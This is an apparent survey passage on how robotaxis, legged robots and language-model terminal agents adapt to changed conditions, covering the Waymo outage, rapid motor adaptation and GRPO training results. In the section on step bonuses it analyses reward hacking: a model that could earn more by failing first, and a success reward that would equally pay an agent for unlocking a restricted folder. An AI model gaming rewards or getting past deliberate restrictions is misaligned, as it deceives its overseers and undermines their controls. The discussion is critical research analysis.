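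Such a backlog can build up quickly. Suppose remote staff can answer 60 requests a minute and normally receive 20. If a power cut raises that to 90, the queue grows by 30 a minute. After 20 minutes, 600 requests are waiting, and a car that asks for help will wait ten minutes. Each car's decision to ask may be sensible if somebody will answer promptly, but the power cut makes that assumption false for the whole fleet at once.

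SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, reports that more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled and that people had to retrieve cars manually in at least 63 cases. The Voice of San Francisco describes almost 1,600 "stoppages", which may count some cars more than once. A count of stoppages seems more likely than a count of separate cars, since Waymo had just over 2,500 cars across all its cities. City dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency workers, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports one wait of 53 minutes.

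Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some stopped robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing them could require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the software and remote staff treat each car separately. The power cut also disrupted mobile phone networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo blames the backlog and doesn't mention lost connections, but a larger disaster could cut cars off from remote staff altogether.

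Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than faulty software in the cars. The distinction affects the remedy. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, calls for backup remote operations. Waymo's changes include giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross junctions more decisively where the traffic lights are out. Cars with this information have less need to request confirmation, but fewer confirmations also give people fewer chances to catch the cars' mistakes.

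### When the person makes the mistake

Remote help can also fail when the person answers promptly. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant whether the bus had its signals on. The NTSB reports that the assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car passed the bus while its stop arms were extended. Nobody was hurt. Stopping to ask was cautious, but the car then relied on the answer without effectively checking it against its own sensor data.

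Some companies let remote staff drive the car, which creates other risks. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes two Tesla crashes in Austin while remote operators were driving. In July 2025, an operator took over after a safety monitor in the car asked for help, then drove the car over a kerb and into a metal fence. In January 2026, another operator drove a car into a construction barricade at about 9 mph. Two crashes are too few to establish how often remote driving fails, but they show that handing over control doesn't by itself put a car in a safe state.

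Even waiting can use up the resources an agent needs to recover. In July 2026, idling Waymo cars ran out of charge in holiday traffic in San Francisco and blocked the road for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). A car with an empty battery can't pull over, even if a remote assistant tells it where to go. An agent that stops to wait should therefore set a deadline for moving somewhere safer while it still can.

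## Training and designing agents to adapt

Designers can give an agent separate steps for detecting a change, diagnosing it and replanning, or they can train a policy under enough different conditions that it adjusts its behaviour without explicitly flagging a change. Researchers have studied the second approach most in walking robots. Recent training methods for language-model agents combine parts of both.

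### Learning under varied conditions

Domain randomisation means randomly varying a simulator's properties during training so that the policy learns to cope with the variation. For example, Li, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, trained a four-legged robot with motors at 50% to 150% of normal strength, on surfaces from very slippery to very rough, and with a body up to 3 kg lighter or 7 kg heavier than usual.

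A policy that uses only the current observation has to compromise between these conditions. Suppose the delivery robot must be able to stop within 2 metres. It can brake at 6 m/s² on a dry road and 1 m/s² on ice, so its highest safe speeds are 4.9 m/s and 2 m/s. If it can't tell which surface it is on, it has to drive at 2 m/s everywhere. If it keeps a record of how its wheels responded to the last few commands, it can work out which surface it is on and speed up when the road is dry.

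Ashish Kumar and three colleagues introduced a way to train this ability in 2021, called rapid motor adaptation, or RMA. It has two stages:

1. A policy learns to walk in a randomised simulator that supplies it with the hidden conditions, such as friction and load.
2. A second network, the adaptation module, learns to estimate those conditions, or a compressed version of them, from the robot's recent observations and actions. The simulator provides the right answers.

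On the real robot, the module's estimate takes the place of the true values:

φ̂ₜ = f(hₜ), and aₜ ~ π(· | oₜ, φ̂ₜ)

Here hₜ is the recent history, f is the adaptation module and φ̂ₜ is its estimate. The policy π uses that estimate and the current observation oₜ to choose the action aₜ. The estimate changes at every step, so the robot doesn't need a threshold for deciding that the environment has changed.

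Li, Ai and colleagues applied this design to damage and extra loads. Their module uses the last 20 steps, or 0.4 seconds, to estimate the range of each joint and the mass of the body. When they suddenly changed either one during a simulated run, the estimates settled on the new values within 0.4 seconds, the time the window takes to fill with motion from after the change. A window of about 50 steps gave more accurate estimates, but it would mix old and new motion for one second after a change.

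A real robot with this system kept walking with one leg locked or with a 5 kg load, while policies without online adaptation failed. In simulation, the system did much better than a policy that chose actions directly from the history without estimating anything first.

The training had covered these changes, and the real tests used flat ground and a constant forward speed. The module can represent a problem only in terms of joints and mass, so if a strap caught on a door handle and held the robot back, the module might output an estimate of a heavier body.

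Other recent systems differ in how explicit the estimate is. *DexFormer* (2026) has no separate estimation module. It trains one policy on robot hands of many random shapes, and the policy infers from recent motion how the current hand behaves. A survey, *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025), reports that similar methods have now been applied to humanoid robots. *Adaptive-MHE* (2026), designed for legged robots that also handle objects, explicitly and continually estimates the properties of the robot and its load from recent motion, then uses the updated model to plan the next movements.

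An explicit estimate is useful because an engineer can read it. If a policy compensates for a weakening motor without reporting the change, engineers may not notice the fault until the motor stops.

### Training on altered terminal tasks

A simulator can vary friction by changing one number, but a terminal task has no such setting for each of its assumptions. Singh and colleagues therefore used AGNI to generate altered tasks for training as well as testing. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, mainly with a reinforcement-learning method called GRPO. The model attempts each task 16 times, and GRPO compares each attempt with the others:

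Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the 16 attempts) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

The reward rᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Training makes the actions in an attempt more likely if Aᵢ is positive and less likely if it is negative. If 4 of the 16 attempts succeed, Aᵢ is 1.7 for each success and −0.6 for each failure. If all 16 fail, Aᵢ is zero for every attempt and the model learns nothing from the task, so the altered tasks can't be too hard for the model.

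Each training set had 8,000 tasks. The first contained only original tasks. The "unpaired" set had 4,000 originals and altered versions of 4,000 other tasks, while the "paired" set had 4,000 originals and altered versions of the same tasks. The table gives success rates on 140 pairs of Endless Terminals tasks that were not used in training. The last column is the success rate on altered tasks divided by the rate on originals.

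| Training of Qwen3-8B | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Gap | Share of success kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 7.1% | 29.2 points | 20% |
| GRPO, originals only | 56.9% | 11.1% | 45.8 | 20% |
| ECHO, originals only | 68.7% | 26.3% | 42.4 | 38% |
| GRPO, unpaired | 56.2% | 27.6% | 28.6 | 49% |
| GRPO, paired | 59.8% | 29.5% | 30.4 | 49% |

Ordinary GRPO training made the model better at terminal tasks in general but left it about as bad at coping with changes. The gap between its success with and without changes widened from 29.2 to 45.8 points, but this doesn't mean the model became more rigid, because it kept about a fifth of its success under changes both before and after training.

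Adding altered tasks raised the share kept to about half without hurting performance on the original tasks. Pairing the tasks added only 1.9 points on 140 tasks, which could easily be chance. The larger Qwen3-14B also benefited, rising from 24.6% to 35.5% on altered tasks.

The ECHO result deserves more attention than Singh and colleagues give it. ECHO also trains the model to predict what the terminal will print. When trained without any altered tasks, it did almost as well on the altered tests as GRPO did when trained with them. This fits Amayuelas and colleagues' argument that agents should learn to predict their environments, since unexpected results may be easier to detect when the model has made a definite prediction. The experiments with altered training tasks used GRPO, so they don't show whether combining ECHO with altered tasks would work better than using either alone.

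### Labels and rewards for the right steps

Singh and colleagues also had the model label each command as execute, inspect, diagnose, revise or verify, according to its purpose. Adding this instruction only at test time raised the paired model's success on altered tasks from 29.5% to 32.6%. A model trained with the instruction from the start reached 37.9%. The instruction also explains when to use each label, and some of the gain may come from that advice, much as a warning about faulty tools helped some models in ToolMaze.

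The next experiment gave the model small bonuses for particular steps, on top of the reward of 1 for success.

| Extra reward | Original tasks | Altered tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 37.9% |
| Getting a failed command to work, and a final check | 69.6% | 38.0% |
| New fixes after a diagnosis | 53.9% | 25.1% |
| New fixes, a final check and declaring the task finished | 67.0% | 38.8% |

The bonuses changed the model's behaviour far more than its success on altered tasks. With the first bonus, the share of runs with a final check rose from 49.4% to 87.3%, but the model declared the task finished in only 0.3% of runs. With the second, the model followed 88.2% of failures with a diagnosis or revision, up from 31.5%, but the share of its commands that failed also rose, from 17.0% to 41.2%.

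The second bonus may explain why. A successful run with no failed commands earned 1. A successful run with a failed command, a "diagnose" label and two new fixes could earn 1 + 0.2 − 0.05, or 1.15, so the model could earn more by making a mistake first. Singh and colleagues had designed the rules so that unsuccessful runs couldn't gain this way, but successful ones still could. The bonuses also depended only on labels and commands, not on whether the diagnosis was correct.

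The main reward has a different weakness. It is 1 whenever the grading script passes, so an agent gets the same reward for unlocking a folder it should have left alone as for repairing a real fault. Training on this reward could make an agent better at getting past deliberate restrictions. Including tasks in which the agent succeeds by stopping or asking, such as the impossible tasks in STT-Arena, might help guard against this.

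### Editing the examples an agent learns from

Hui and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, to imitate 2,212 recorded runs. Even successful runs often included blind retries or ended without a final check, so the researchers had a language model reorder, delete or rewrite parts of each run in three passes. The first pass put a diagnosis after each disruption, the second made the agent look at the current state before continuing, and the third added a check of the final result.

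The next table shows the effect on the STT-Arena benchmark. The column for solvable tasks combines the published scores for easy, medium and hard tasks.

| Training of Qwen3-4B | Solvable tasks | Impossible tasks | Overall | Average tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7% | 10.0% | 10.6% | 7.6 |
| Imitating unedited runs | 19.5% | 47.0% | 23.1% | 32.7 |
| Imitating edited runs | 19.6% | 61.1% | 25.1% | 15.3 |
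| Edited runs, then reinforcement learning | 21.5% | 64.4% | 27.2% | not given |

Hui and colleagues report that their agent scored 25.11% after imitation alone and 27.17% after the reinforcement learning that followed.

Editing the runs cut the number of tool calls by more than half but barely changed success on solvable tasks. More than 90% of the overall gain came from the 30 impossible tasks. The edits apparently taught the model to recognise impossible tasks sooner, without making it much better at finding another way to complete solvable ones.

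Hui and colleagues' claim that the final agent outperforms frontier models is true of only some of them. Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher, at 35.4% overall. GLM-5.1, a much larger model that scored 27.3%, completed about 25% of the solvable tasks, compared with the agent's 21.5%, although Hui and colleagues describe the agent as matching it.

Editing is also risky when the environment changes. If an editor moves a tool's reply to earlier in a run, the tool might not have given that reply at that point. The model would then learn from a history that could not have happened.

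### Changing the tools instead of the agent

Some failures are easier to prevent by changing the environment. Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Aegis*, examined 142 failed runs from five benchmarks covering airline bookings, shop orders, computer files, customer records and medical records. They then modified the tools and left the agents alone:

- **Reporting the current state.** The command that changes folders now also returns the name and contents of the new folder.
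- **Showing what is missing.** A tool that returns only some of a patient's records now states how many there are in total.
- **Doing routine calculations.** A product search also returns the products sorted by price.
- **Checking the rules.** The airline's booking tool refuses changes that its policy forbids, and each reservation shows whether the customer can modify it.
- **Combining common steps.** A request for a customer's profile also returns the customer's orders.

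Success rates rose by 6.7% to 12.5% on average, depending on the benchmark. The three main models, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o3, date from 2025, so current models may gain less. Fixing one problem sometimes exposed another. Missing information had caused GPT-4.1 to fail 10 of 30 medical tasks. The new tools eliminated those failures, but the agent then read so many records that it ran out of its text allowance in four tasks.

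The Aegis benchmarks don't change mid-task, so these results don't measure adaptation. But reporting the current state should help an agent that would otherwise rely on an old observation. A rule check inside the booking tool would also apply the current policy even if the agent had read an older version.

Combining steps could have the opposite effect. If a tool returns a customer's orders before the agent needs them, the orders may change before the agent acts, so the tool should check them again when the agent requests a refund or a cancellation.

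In Singh and colleagues' disclosure experiment, a description of the change recovered most of the lost performance, which suggests that clear reporting could help a lot. But a tool may not report a change until the agent has already done half the work, and agent developers often can't modify other companies' tools.

### When the tools change between tasks

Agents also need to cope with software that changes from month to month. *The World Won't Stay Still* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents ProEvolve, a system that generates successive versions of the same environment. It represents an online shop as a graph whose points are types of data, such as a customer number or an order, and whose links are tools that lead from one type to another.

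Each sequence starts with the original shop. The second version adds a capability, such as paying in instalments. The third adds shortcuts, such as a single tool that finds everything a customer has bought. The last removes some tools or data. Because the graph records what depends on what, a program can update the tools, data and tasks together. Li, Xie and colleagues generated 200 versions of the shop and 3,000 tasks, plus a smaller set for airline bookings.

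This table gives the average share of each task's stages that five models completed in the shop.

| Model | Original | Capability added | Shortcuts added | Tools or data removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 56% | 65% | 77% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 49% | 46% | 62% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 53% | 52% | 49% | 46% |
| Qwen3-235B | 59% | 63% | 46% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43% | 57% | 54% | 45% |

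After the removals, GPT-5 completed less of each task than in the original shop but averaged 20.6 tool calls instead of 8.1. Li, Xie and colleagues attribute this to GPT-5 repeating calls without ever recovering from an error.

The tasks also differ from version to version, so comparisons between versions don't isolate the effect of each change, although the paper describes them as doing so. GPT-5 may have scored 77% with the shortcuts partly because that version's tasks were easier.

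A separate experiment with memory is closer to the problem of outdated assumptions. Li, Xie and colleagues gave agents either a full record of their work in earlier versions or a written summary of it. Most models made fewer tool calls but completed no more of each task, and some completed less. DeepSeek-V3.2 was an exception and did better with either kind of memory.

Claude Opus 4.5 did better with the full record and worse with the summary. Li, Xie and colleagues suggest that summaries contain overly general claims about tools that no longer exist. A note such as "use the refund tool" leaves out when the tool last worked and in which version of the shop. Agents that keep notes between tasks should probably record both, to help them decide which notes to check first.

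### Adaptation or familiarity

A model trained on generated changes may learn to adapt, or it may only learn what that generator's changes usually look like. After thousands of AGNI tasks, for example, it might learn that a failing command is often a fake one and check for a fake first. That would help on AGNI's tests but not when a real server runs out of disk space.

The test tasks in Singh and colleagues' main experiment were new to the model, but GPT-5.5 had created their changes with the same method it used for the training tasks. They also tested the models on TB-Lite, whose original tasks come from another source. Qwen3-8B's success on altered TB-Lite tasks rose from 2.7% with ordinary GRPO training to 4.1% with the unpaired set and 5.0% with the paired set. For Qwen3-14B, the share of success kept rose from 17% to 29%, a gain nearly as large as on Endless Terminals (38% to 53%). This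 is some evidence that the training carries over to different tasks, but 5% of 118 tasks is only about six, and AGNI generated the changes in TB-Lite too.

STT-Arena has the same limitation, because Qwen-3.5-397B generated both its benchmark and its training tasks using the same procedure. Hui and colleagues acknowledge that relying on one model may favour the kinds of disruption that the model can easily generate. Gains can shrink even on new tasks from the same benchmarks. Aegis's average improvement was 11.8% on the tasks that Song and colleagues had studied and 7.0% on the others.

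A second, independently built generator would allow a better test. Researchers could train one model on AGNI's altered tasks, another on the second generator's and a third only on original tasks, then test all three on both sets of changes. AGNI training raised Qwen3-8B's success on AGNI's tests by about 18 points. A gain of 15 points on the other generator's tests would mean the model had learned something general, while a gain of 2 points would mean it had mostly learned patterns specific to AGNI's changes.

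Real software updates would be a harder test, because nobody designed them so that GPT-5.5 could handle them. Researchers could take past updates that broke programs, put them into tasks the model can already do, and see whether it recovers. They should also include updates that look alarming but don't affect the plan, since an agent that stops to investigate every unfamiliar message could pass a test made up only of breaking updates and still be too slow to use.
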